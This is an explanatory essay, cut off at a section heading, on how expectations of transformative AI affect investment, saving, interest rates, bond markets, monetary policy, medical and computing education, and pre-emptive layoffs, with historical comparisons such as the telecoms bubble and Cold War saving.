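The telecoms boom of the 1990s was based on a mistaken figure for the growth of internet traffic. Executives and officials often repeated that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. It had grown that fast briefly in the mid-1990s, but by the end of the decade it was only doubling every year. Companies borrowed heavily and laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed. Equipment makers lent customers the money to buy their products, and Lucent alone promised about $8 billion in such loans.

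Telecoms shares lost about $2 trillion in the crash, and roughly half a million people in the industry lost their jobs. WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002 with more than $100 billion of assets on its books, partly because of an accounting fraud that the crash helped expose. Global Crossing, which had built undersea cables around the world, had reported assets of about $22 billion, and investors from Singapore bought a controlling stake for $250 million. By most estimates, less than 5% of the new American fibre was in use at the time. Other companies later bought capacity cheaply, which helped make streaming video affordable.

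### Whether such bubbles are worth having

Some people conclude that society should welcome such bubbles. In October 2025 Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called AI an industrial bubble and said society would benefit from the inventions it left behind, even if many investors lost money. A serious economic argument supports this view. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their innovations create, so investors who count only their own profits will put too little into new technology. Excessive optimism may correct this underinvestment. By this argument, railway shareholders paid for a network that benefited everyone else.

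The argument depends on whether the assets last long enough for people to find a use for them after the crash. Railway embankments last for more than a century and fibre for decades, so fibre lost hardly anything by lying unused for three years. In 2025 the large cloud companies spread the cost of their servers over five or six years, and some critics thought even that was too long. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus. If that equipment loses its value evenly over five years, a campus that stands idle for three years after a crash loses about $3.4 billion, or 41% of what it cost.

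Besides chips, a crash would leave behind trained models, research findings, skilled engineers and better power grids, most of which would outlast the chips. Old chips can stay useful for longer than expected if computing power is scarce. In a crash it would probably be plentiful, though university laboratories and small companies might be glad to buy it cheaply.

An AI investment boom should be compared with a slower boom, since few people propose no investment at all. Overbuilding early does less harm when what is built improves slowly. A mile of railway finished in 1847 was about as good as one finished in 1852, so starting early mainly cost the interest on the money. Chips get much better every few years, so a company that builds ahead of demand gets less computing power for its money than one that waits for customers. It has a good reason not to wait if it expects the first company to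 reach AGI to take the whole market, but all the companies are buying chips and at most one of them can win that way.

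## Saving, retirement and interest rates

Someone who expects AI to transform the world soon may change how much they save as well as what they invest in. Saving means giving up something now to have more later, so it makes little sense to people who expect to be either rich or dead by then. A forty-year-old may stop paying into a pension because they think AI will make everyone wealthy by 2035, or because they think it will kill everyone by then. If AI does neither, they will be short of money in old age.

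### Why hope and fear both discourage saving

Economists often write the link between such expectations and interest rates as

*r* = *ρ* + *h* + *γg*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, at which people are content with the amount they save. The other terms are:

- *ρ*, impatience, or the yearly return people want simply for waiting
- *h*, the yearly risk that they will die and never spend the money
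- *g*, the yearly growth they expect in what they can consume
- *γ*, how fast extra income loses value as people get richer (when *γ* is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich, and when *γ* is 2, a quarter as much)

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives an example in which *ρ* is 1%, *γ* is 1 and there is no risk of death. If people expect to get 1% richer each year, *r* is 2%, close to the usual level in rich countries. If they expect AI to raise growth to 30% a year, *r* is 31%. Expecting a risk of extinction also raises *r*, which is 7% with 1% growth and a 5% yearly risk.

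One household can't change the market rate. If a bank pays 2% but a customer would need 31% to be willing to save, she will spend more now and borrow what she can. If everyone does this, savings become scarce and the rate rises.

This version of the relation assumes that people know how fast they will get richer. When they don't, cautious people save more in case things go badly, and economists allow for this by subtracting ½*γ*²*v* from *r*, where *v* is the variance of growth. With *ρ* at 1%, *h* at zero and *γ* at 2, *r* is 3% if people are sure of 1% growth. If they expect 5% growth with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, *v* is 0.04 and *r* is 1 + 10 − 8, which is also 3%. The interest rate alone therefore doesn't show that people in the second case expect much faster growth.

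### When people save more instead

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy in which transformative AI takes over all human work and raises productivity growth from 1.8% to 30% a year. The wages that workers used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of this AI labour is proportional to

(*k* / *K*)^*λ*,

where *k* is the household's capital on the day the AI arrives, *K* is the average household's capital, and *λ* measures how much wealth matters. If *λ* is 0, every household gets the same share. If *λ* is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour, and if *λ* is 2, it gets 21% more.

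How much people save depends on *λ*. When it is 0, they save less, as in the standard relation, and consume more than the economy produces for the first five to twelve years. When it is 1, they initially save about 80% of output, because their wealth on the day of arrival permanently determines their income. Since everyone does this, nobody ends up with a larger share, and they have all given up consumption without gaining anything. Maresca calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma and accepts that the 80% figure is extreme.

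Interest rates also rise, which is odd when savings are so plentiful. The reason is that only capital counts towards a share of the AI labour. Someone who lends money instead of buying capital gives up part of that claim and wants high interest in return. Maresca took the probability of arrival in each year from two sources: the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus. The model gives these interest rates for the first year:

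| | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***λ* = 0** | 3.1% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 5.7% |
| ***λ* = 1** | 9.9% | 16.3% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| ***λ* = 4** | 10.9% | 18.5% | 13.3% | 15.4% |

A year later Maresca reached nearly the opposite conclusion about interest rates. In the newer model, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises, the rate on safe assets falls to almost zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. Unlike in the earlier model, many workers can't buy risky investments such as shares. They expect to lose their wages and can't buy a stake in the AI, so they put all they can into safe assets and accept very low rates as they compete to lend to safe borrowers. According to Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, Maresca thinks the two papers "bracket the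 range of theoretical possibilities".

Neither paper shows what people do, but both undermine the idea that a believer in transformative AI doesn't need a pension. A believer could safely go without one only if the gains will reach people who own nothing. One who expects the gains to go to the owners of capital has more reason to save than a sceptic does.

### What bond markets show

If beliefs about AI change how much people want to save, interest rates should partly reflect those beliefs. Chow and colleagues first checked whether expected growth moves real rates. They used inflation-linked government bonds and surveys of professional forecasters, which covered up to 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates.

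In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Three years later, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth still didn't show up in interest rates.

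One objection is that AI may create new things worth buying, such as treatments for ageing. Extra money would then stay valuable however rich people became, and they would have no reason to save less. A contributor to the discussion of *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* accepted this as a weakness in the argument, but still took low rates as evidence that most investors don't expect AGI soon.

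If investors see a 10% chance that money will be useless to them in 30 years, because everyone will be either extremely rich or dead, a bond that pays out then loses 10% of its value. That adds less than 0.4 percentage points to its yield, the yearly return for someone who buys it now and keeps it. A 50% chance would add about 2.4 points. Low long-term rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident of such a future, but weak evidence that they put its probability below 10%.

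Uncertainty also makes beliefs about growth harder to detect in interest rates. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer from spending on AI that long-run growth will average about 7% a year, with substantial risk. They calculate that this raises the risk-free rate by only about half a percentage point. If people had been sure of 2% growth and became sure of 7%, the standard relation with *γ* at 1 would give a rise of five percentage points.

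*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) takes a different approach, examining how US government bonds reacted to news. It covers 30 dates between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. A fall of 0.1 point raises the price of a bond that pays out in 20 years by about 2%. The decline usually began ten to fifteen trading days before the release, perhaps because outsiders had tried some of the models early.

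Other news moves bonds too, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the real release dates with thousands of sets of random dates. After adjusting for the number of bonds they checked, they found that chance alone would produce such large moves about 4% of the time over the 15 trading days on either side of a release. Over 30 days the figure was 13%, too high to rule out chance.

The pattern was clearer when the release dates were split by how AGI forecasts moved. Yields fell significantly around the 17 dates when forecasters on Metaculus moved their median date for AGI closer, but didn't change significantly around the other 13, when forecasters moved it further away. The result doesn't depend on any single release, though leaving out two or three can make it statistically insignificant.

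Yields fell, whereas the standard relation predicts a rise if AI news made people expect faster growth. With *γ* at 2, that relation implies that the average release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the fall in expected annual growth would total almost 1.5 points, which is hard to reconcile with investors' enthusiasm for AI shares.

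Andrews and Farboodi also tested whether a change in the chance of extreme outcomes could fully explain the changes in bond prices. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should affect both prices by the same proportion. But the price of long-term ordinary bonds rose relative to inflation-linked ones, so something else must have changed too, possibly investors' expectations of inflation.

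Economists have proposed several other explanations. In Maresca's newer model, good news for AI may be bad news for the wage earners who buy safe bonds. Ricardo Caballero suggests that AI makes the rich richer, and they save much of what they gain. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, think faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. But the price of insurance against an American default showed no strong pattern around the releases, which counts somewhat against that idea. The effect may also depend on whether anyone can download the model. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields rose around releases of models with downloadable weights and fell around the others.

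All of these explanations fit the data to some degree, so we can't tell from the bond market what investors expect from AI, though it gives some reason to think they take large effects seriously. These figures show no sign of investors turning away from saving, because yields fall when people want to hold more bonds.

### Saving under the threat of war

The Cold War is a better comparison for people who fear transformative AI. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least 50%. By 1989 the share was 29%. Someone who believed they had a 50% chance of dying in such a war within ten years would put their yearly risk, *h*, at about 6.7%, enough to make most saving look pointless.

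*Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1986) added measures of the perceived threat to a standard statistical model of American saving since the Second World War. Slemrod hypothesized that a greater threat shortens the future people plan for, so they consume more now. An earlier version, *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1982), found a large effect on private saving, but Slemrod did not consider the tests conclusive. Taxes, pensions, inflation and many other things also changed over those decades, and some may have changed along with the fear of war.

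Slemrod (1990), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared 19 rich countries in 1981–84 and found that a 10% increase in the share of people who thought a world war likely was associated with a private saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower. That is a very large difference, given that many people may have given the fear little thought after the poll. With only 19 countries, part of the difference could be due to national traits that affect both pessimism and saving.

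The evidence about individuals is more convincing. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992; journal version 1993) used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be adding to their savings and more likely to be running them down. The link held after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. But fear wasn't randomly assigned, and someone with little interest in the future might both save little and expect the worst.

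Two studies from Malawi, which Chow and colleagues describe, come closer to showing cause and effect. When a new AIDS treatment reached some places before others, people who could expect to live longer saved more. In an experiment, researchers corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live, and they then invested more in farming and livestock. The second study is especially relevant because only the belief changed. Both studies concern a person's own death, but a parent who fears extinction has even less reason to save than one who fears dying young, because no children would be left to inherit.

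### A date for the end of the world

Harold Camping, a Christian radio broadcaster in California, predicted that believers would be taken up to heaven on May 21, 2011, and that the world would end five months later. For *The economics of faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) offered some of his followers a choice between money before May 21 and money after it. Someone certain of leaving the world that day should prefer five dollars now to any sum in June. Someone who has private doubts, or who just enjoys belonging to the group, should choose the later money if the sum is large enough.

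Religioscope's *Apocalypticism experiment finds believers forego economic incentives in their end times beliefs* (2013) reports that the followers turned down money they would have wanted if they had expected to be there to spend it. Changing the sums made no difference. Augenblick and colleagues conclude in the 2012 working paper that the beliefs were extreme but sincere.

Some of Camping's followers had given up much more than an experimental prize. Discover's *The May 21 Non-Apocalypse* quotes a radio report about Adrienne Martinez, 27, who had wanted to go to medical school until she began listening to his station. She asked, "Why are we going to work for more money?" and she and her husband decided to spend the time they thought they had left with their baby daughter.

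These cases show that a sincere belief about the end of the world can override ordinary financial incentives, but they are a poor guide to how many people would act on a belief about AI. Camping gave his followers a single date and complete certainty, while most people who expect transformative AI have a range of dates in mind and are not sure it will come at all. The followers who stayed with the group until the spring of 2011 were also the ones most likely to act on their beliefs.

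Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could wipe out humanity, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he had stopped saving for retirement because he didn't expect the world to be around. His case shows that expecting catastrophe from AI can lead someone to stop saving. But he is one man whose job is to think about extinction, so it doesn't show whether many others have done the same. Surveys like those of 1990 could measure that if they asked each respondent when they expect transformative AI, how much they save and whether they still plan to have children.

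### The price of a missing decade

Suppose a woman of thirty decides that AI will make savings pointless. She stops paying $6,000 a year into her pension and spends the money instead. At forty she changes her mind and starts again. If her investments would have earned 5% a year after inflation, the ten missing payments would have grown by then to

6,000 × (1.05¹⁰ − 1) / 0.05 ≈ $75,500.

Over another 25 years at 5%, that grows to about 3.39 times as much, so at 65 she has about $256,000 less than she would have had, in today's money. To catch up, she would have to save about $5,350 a year on top of her usual $6,000 from age 40 until she retires. If her employer would have added 50 cents for every dollar she saved, the gap would be $383,000. With a 3% return and no employer match, it would be $144,000.

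She did have the $60,000 to spend, and if she used it to pay off high-interest debt she may have lost nothing. But each dollar she spent would, if saved, have grown to about $4.26 on average by the time she was 65. Even if she thought there was a 50% chance that money would be useless to her by then, a saved dollar would have had an expected value of $2.13. That value falls below a dollar only if she puts the chance above about 77%. An impatient person might stop saving at a lower probability, while someone with no other income in old age should need a higher one, because the first few thousand dollars a year matter most.

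Even a firm believer in short timelines may therefore have reason to keep saving. The case for stopping is weaker still if AI does arrive and rewards people who own capital, as in Maresca's model with *λ* at 1. The woman would then miss out on those rewards because she had spent the money on slightly better holidays for ten years instead of investing it.

### Setting interest rates by expected AI

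Central banks face a similar temptation on a larger scale. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and two of President Trump's choices for the Federal Reserve, Stephen Miran for its board and Kevin Warsh for its chair, all argued that coming gains from AI justified cutting interest rates. As the economist Paul Krugman summarises their case, AI will lower inflation by making workers more productive and goods cheaper to produce, so the Fed can cut rates now. In *No, AI Doesn't Justify Lower Interest Rates*, he grants that this isn't complete nonsense but rejects the conclusion.

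Households and companies can spend in anticipation of a boom long before it produces anything, as with the news shocks that Beaudry and Portier studied. Data centres already compete for builders, electricity and memory chips, and people whose shares have risen feel able to buy more. In the standard relation with *γ* at 1, if growth of 1% makes a real rate of 2% appropriate, an expected rise in growth to 2% makes 3% appropriate. A central bank that cuts the real rate to 1% in anticipation has then set it two points too low. If everyone later realises that the growth isn't coming, the appropriate rate goes back to 2%, and 1% is still too low. This is only a rough guide, since the relation describes the long run and central banks have to deal with the next year or two.

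Supporters of lower rates can point to the 1990s. In 1996 Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chair, resisted calls to raise rates despite low unemployment because he suspected that computers were making workers more productive than official figures showed. He was largely right. Productivity growth picked up, and inflation stayed modest while unemployment kept falling. If the Fed had raised rates because it lacked clear proof of the productivity gains, it might have put people out of work unnecessarily.

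But Greenspan was responding to gains that he thought had already begun, and he kept the Fed's main rate at 5.25% that year instead of cutting it in advance. In Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026), Austan Goolsbee, the president of the Chicago Fed, makes a related distinction between 1995 and 1999. In 1995 few people had noticed the productivity boom, so output could rise before spending did, and inflation eased. By 1999 everyone expected the boom to continue and was spending accordingly. Between June 1999 and May 2000 the Fed raised its rate from 4.75% to 6.5%. Goolsbee argues that if today resembles 1999, the Fed should watch for inflation and be more willing to raise rates. AI is already widely known, which favours the comparison with 1999.

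So far, the effects on prices that economists can see are mostly upward. In *How is AI influencing interest rates*, written for the Minneapolis Fed, Horwich (2026) reports that investment in data centres is pushing rates up, though weaker investment in housing offsets this for now. AI may yet lower inflation, but there was no clear evidence by August that it had. According to Blockworks, Warsh expects the building boom to raise measured prices over the next year and AI to hold them down only later.

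KfW (2026), a German state-owned bank, also warns of the danger of cutting interest rates for productivity gains that then fail to appear. If the Fed did this, spending would outrun what the economy can produce. Inflation would reduce the value of wages and savings, and the Fed would eventually have to raise rates sharply, perhaps just as AI companies were struggling to repay their loans. A central bank could also make the opposite mistake and cause needless unemployment by raising rates to restrain an AI boom that never comes.

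It is hard to show that expectations of AI have already changed monetary policy. Blockworks suggests that belief in AI best explains why Warsh voted to leave rates unchanged with inflation well above the Fed's 2% target, but that is the newsletter's inference, and other members may have had other reasons. Krugman thinks Trump's officials wanted lower rates anyway and found a more respectable argument for them in AI. If he is right, belief in AI would not be to blame even if a cut caused inflation. The Fed meets eight times a year, so waiting for evidence of higher productivity usually delays a cut by months, whereas bringing inflation back down can take years.

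## Education, hiring and layoffs decided in advance

Students and employers have to act on forecasts because training takes years, and some of those forecasts now concern AI. If nobody begins a four-year course this year, it will produce no graduates four years from now. A firm that hires no beginners now will have fewer experienced workers later.

### How a wrong forecast becomes a shortage

Engineering degrees take years and follow a strict curriculum, so the supply of engineers lags behind demand. Kuehn and Salzman add that firms can't easily use other workers instead, which can push engineers' wages up sharply in the short term. In Richard Freeman's *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976), students choose engineering based on current salaries but enter the job market about four years later. High salaries attract too many students, their arrival pushes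 salaries down, and the lower salaries discourage the next students. Syverson later extended the model to cover 1948 to 1986 and found that it followed engineering enrolment closely.

A mistaken forecast about AI could start such a cycle. Suppose employers need 10,000 new engineers a year, and 10,000 students normally start a four-year course. Starting salaries rise by 0.5% for every 1% shortfall in graduates, and every 1% rise in salaries attracts 1.6% more students. In 2026, a forecast that AI will soon do engineers' work deters 3,000 people from enrolling. By 2027 everyone knows the forecast was wrong, but the class that started in 2026 is still small.

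| Year | Graduates | Starting salary | Students starting the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2026** | 10,000 | normal | 7,000 |
| **2030** | 7,000 | 15% above normal | 12,400 |
| **2034** | 12,400 | 12% below normal | 8,080 |
| **2038** | 8,080 | 9.6% above normal | about 11,500 |

Employers run short of graduates in 2030, three years after everyone stopped believing the forecast. High salaries that year lead to a glut in 2034, which hurts graduates who were about 14 when the forecast came out. Each swing is 80% as large as the one before, because 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8.

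Real students look beyond today's salaries. According to the National Academies, the market settles faster if students look further ahead and if people can change fields without long training. Immigration also helps, because American employers can bring in engineers from abroad within about a year. In the example, students who looked ahead in 2030 would realise that the high salaries couldn't last, so fewer would rush in. But looking ahead also caused the first mistake, because students who watched only salaries, as Freeman assumed, would have ignored the forecast about AI.

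### The advice to stop training radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers that nobody on stage objected and that he himself found the argument compelling.

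Becoming a radiologist in the United States takes at least ten years after college: four in medical school, one in general medicine, four in a radiology residency and one or two in a fellowship. A student who entered medical school in 2016 would have started work as a radiologist in 2026 at the earliest, when Hinton's longer deadline ran out, so the training would have been wasted if he was right.

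Warnings about AI put some medical students off radiology. In March 2018, Bo Gong and colleagues surveyed 322 students from all 17 Canadian medical schools. Ridley's *Are medical students avoiding radiology because of AI?* reports that 70 ranked radiology first, but 84 said they would have done so if they had not considered AI. AI had therefore put off about one in six of those who would otherwise have ranked it first. Becker's Hospital Review reports that a later survey across 32 American medical schools also found one in six.

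Surveys on whether AI deters students from radiology asked different questions and found effects ranging from small to very large. *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology* (Sit, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) reports 484 replies from 19 medical schools, with 49% of the students saying AI made them less likely to consider radiology. *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* reports that 26 of 101 students in São Paulo had considered the specialty, and 11 of those had dropped the idea because of AI. In *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, only 9.6% of 281 students said AI would change their choice of specialty, though another third said it might.

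The British figure is a poor measure of how many radiologists the country lost, because many of those students would not have chosen radiology anyway. The Canadian figure is more useful because it covers people who would have put the specialty first. But they were answering a hypothetical question, and another applicant may take the place of anyone who drops out.

### Whether the supply of radiologists fell

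In the United States, other applicants did take nearly all the places. The number of training posts in diagnostic radiology rose from 1,099 in 2018 to 1,230 in 2025, according to APDR, the association of radiology programme directors. In the national match, which assigns doctors to training posts, between 0 and 35 of these posts went unfilled each year. Over the eight years, 105 of 9,248 posts went unfilled, so fear of AI could have accounted for vacancies in at most 1.1% of them. In a match held before Hinton spoke, 137 of about a thousand posts had gone unfilled at first.

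Radiology had far more applicants than posts. The number of applicants never fell below 2,274 between 2017 and 2021, according to *Diversity in radiology*, and only about 67% of applicants won a place in 2023, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025). Hinton's advice therefore had no measurable effect on the number of American doctors entering radiology. But these figures don't measure whether some of the best candidates went elsewhere, or whether hospitals would have pressed for more posts if even more students had wanted them.

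The effect could still grow. APDR found that radiology applications had fallen 15.5% from their 2023 peak, though applications to all specialties have also dipped recently. The radiology news site AuntMinnie (2026) reported that 30 of 1,268 posts went unfilled in 2026.

The country is nevertheless short of radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that employers were advertising 7,469 jobs in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days, and that average pay had reached $571,000. The Radiological Society of North America's *As the Radiologist Shortage Continues, The Specialty Copes and Hopes for Change* attributes the shortage to early retirements, a growing number of scans and too little federal money for training posts. The shortage would be much worse if hospitals had followed Hinton's advice. If they had stopped filling training posts in 2018, about 4,400 fewer radiologists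 would have finished their residencies by 2026.

AI did get good at reading scans, as Hinton had forecast and was qualified to judge. Gans distinguishes that forecast from the advice to stop training radiologists, which also depended on how hospitals work. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, explains that most radiology models look for a single condition in one type of image, and many do worse outside the hospital where they were trained. Regulators and insurers have been reluctant to let software work without a doctor. A 2012 study of three hospitals also found that staff radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. When scans become quicker and cheaper, doctors order more of them. After American hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists read each scan faster, but the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000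 and 2008.

In May 2025 Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he thinks he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He has also said that his idea of the job came from a former student who disliked dealing with people and had found a position that involved only interpreting scans.

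### Computer science students

Fewer American students are enrolling in computing. In autumn 2026, enrolment in computer and information science was 12.4% lower than a year earlier at four-year colleges, 12.3% lower at two-year colleges and 10.4% lower among graduate students, according to preliminary figures in the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Undergraduate enrolment as a whole rose by 0.6%, and enrolment in health courses at four-year colleges rose by 6.2%.

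The fall follows a long boom. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, the number of computer science undergraduates rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then dropped to 555 the next year, according to MarketWatch (2026). That is still nearly twice the 2015 number. Some students have moved to related subjects such as data science and data analytics, which had nearly 80,000 students by autumn 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. At graduate level, part of the decline may come from a drop in international students.

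The job market is also weak for beginners. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports that companies have slowed hiring of entry-level software developers. Stanford economists found in American payroll records that the number of developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while older developers did better. Freeman's model would predict lower enrolment after such a fall, even if students never thought about AGI.

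A student who starts a four-year degree in 2026 will look for work in 2030, so choosing a subject involves a forecast. She may avoid computing because last year's graduates can't find jobs, because AI already writes good code, or because she expects AI to do nearly all programming by 2030. Only the third reason depends directly on a belief about future AI, but the first can depend on one indirectly, if employers turned those graduates away because of what they expected AI to do.

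Two-year and four-year courses lost almost the same share of their students, which suggests that students are responding mainly to conditions they can already see. If fear of future AI were the main cause, four-year courses should have lost a larger share, because students on two-year courses will start work in 2028, when AI will have had less time to improve. This is weak evidence, because many two-year students plan to go on to a four-year college.

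According to DoNews' *美国高校计算机专业选课人数二十年来首次下滑* (2026), Jacob Light, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, studied course records from 1,019 colleges. He found that enrolment in computer science courses fell by an average of 4.6% in 2025–26, the first fall in about twenty years. He didn't establish that generative AI had caused it.

### Cutting jobs before AI can do them

Employers have been more open about acting on expectations. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reported on a survey of executives for Harvard Business Review. According to Custers, in *You Cannot Replace the Wisdom You Have Already Fired*, 60% of the 1,006 respondents had reduced headcount in anticipation of what AI would do, while just 2% had made large layoffs because of AI they were actually using.

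The gap between those two figures is partly misleading, since the 60% includes small cuts and the 2% counts only large ones. The survey also counted executives rather than workers, so a firm that left three posts empty counts as much as one that dismissed 3,000 people. But it shows that cutting jobs in advance is common, unless the executives misreported their reasons. Some may have, because a company impresses investors more by saying that AI has made it leaner than by admitting that sales are down or that it hired too many people in 2021.

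Later evidence suggests that such cuts often disappoint. A study reported by Fortune (2026) combined millions of employee reviews with company accounts and hundreds of announcements about AI investments and layoffs. It found that layoffs attributed to AI damaged employees' attitudes to AI, which were among the strongest predictors of whether it made a firm more productive. The researchers concluded that this damage cancelled out the expected gains. In *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles*, Hoque cites a Gartner survey in which 80% of companies had cut staff when they introduced new automation, but firms with deeper cuts earned no better returns. Neither finding proves that the cuts caused the poor results, because firms already in trouble may be more likely to cut staff.

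A few companies have publicly changed course. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. The next year its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began hiring people again. In August 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts it had made after introducing an automated phone system. Both companies were already using the software, so they seem to have misjudged what it could do at the time as well as what it would do later.

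The research firm Forrester predicts that employers will reverse about half of all layoffs attributed to AI, often by hiring people abroad or on lower pay. Custers points out that these firms get their headcount back but not the knowledge of the people who left. Nobody has published a full count of the jobs that employers have restored.

### Fewer beginners now, fewer experts later

Companies can also cut staff by not hiring beginners, which attracts less attention than a layoff. Junior programmers learn how large systems fail by fixing small bugs and writing simple features. If AI takes over that work, the firm saves their salaries, but beginners lose the practice they need to learn this.

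Suppose the software firms in a region hire 1,000 beginners a year, and 400 of them are senior engineers seven years later. If the firms halve their intake for three years from 2026, the region will have 600 fewer senior engineers by 2035. A single firm can replace its missing engineers by hiring from a rival, but the firms can't all do that. The rival also loses the training it paid for, and because of that risk, firms tend to train fewer people than the industry needs even when nobody is worried about AI.

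A firm that stops hiring beginners in 2026 is betting on what AI will be able to do in 2033, as well as next year. If AI can do senior engineers' work by then, the firm will not need the people it didn't train. If AI can do only the junior work, the firm will have too few experienced people to decide what to build and notice when the software is wrong. A manager who expects AI to replace juniors but not seniors therefore has a reason to keep hiring some juniors. Working with AI might help beginners become senior engineers in less than seven years, which would make the gap easier to close.

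The harm is more immediate for young people who don't get hired. People who graduate in a recession typically earn less for about ten years than those who graduate in better times, partly because they start at worse firms and take time to move to better ones. Someone who can't get a first programming job in 2026 may suffer a similar loss, even if employers admit in 2028 that they cut too much.

### When acting early is right

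Some of these choices may turn out well. AI systems can already complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours, and are still improving. A student who skips a computing degree saves four years and tuition if the jobs have gone by 2030. *Do We Expect More from Radiology AI than from Radiologists?* (2021) warns that exaggerated claims could cause a shortage of radiologists, but accepts that medical students should at some point choose other specialties if AI is going to replace radiologists.

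Programmers also lack most of the protections that radiologists have. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. No similar rule requires a person to read a company's code before it is used. Radiology's record is therefore reassuring mainly for jobs where the law, liability or contact with patients keeps people involved. Mousa accepts that other industries differ, citing Facebook, where machines make 94% of decisions about which posts break the rules.

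AI may still reduce the need for radiologists. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says the hospitals could already replace many radiologists with AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, though the article disagrees with him. In *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026), Beger expects radiologists in 2035 to have harder and more interesting work, but expects departments to need fewer of them.

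The harm from being wrong depends on how quickly people can reverse the decision. A student who picks nursing over programming still gets a useful degree. A company that dismisses its call centre staff can usually recruit replacements within months. A hospital system that stops training radiologists would need five years or more after resuming to produce the first new ones, so it should have much stronger evidence before stopping.

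Employers' records could show which jobs were cut before AI could do the work. For each cut, a researcher would need the date AI took over the tasks, if it ever did, and the volume and quality of the work before and after the cut. If the work continued at the same standard without extra contractors or overtime, AI had probably replaced the worker. If the firm dismissed people a year before it had a working system, it was acting on a forecast. Hiring records for the next two years would show whether it had to refill the posts.

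Colleges could ask each applicant who turns down a computing course whether the reason is today's job market, what AI can do now, or what it might do by graduation. Researchers could learn more by giving randomly chosen school leavers accurate information about one of these and seeing which courses they pick. Whether the students were right will become clearer from about 2030, when the smaller classes graduate. If salaries for new programmers then rise quickly and vacancies stay open for months, too many students avoided computing. If the smaller classes still struggle to find work, those who chose another subject were probably right.

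## Neglect of other problems

Expecting transformative AI can draw effort away from other problems in two ways. The first is displacement, where attention, money or skilled people move to AI. A biologist who would have worked on malaria might join an AI safety group instead. The second is deferral, where people leave a problem alone because they expect AI to solve it. A health minister might stop buying bed nets because an AI-designed cure seems close. Displacement does little harm if the total supply of money and people grows fast enough, but deferral can happen even when money is plentiful.

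### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts

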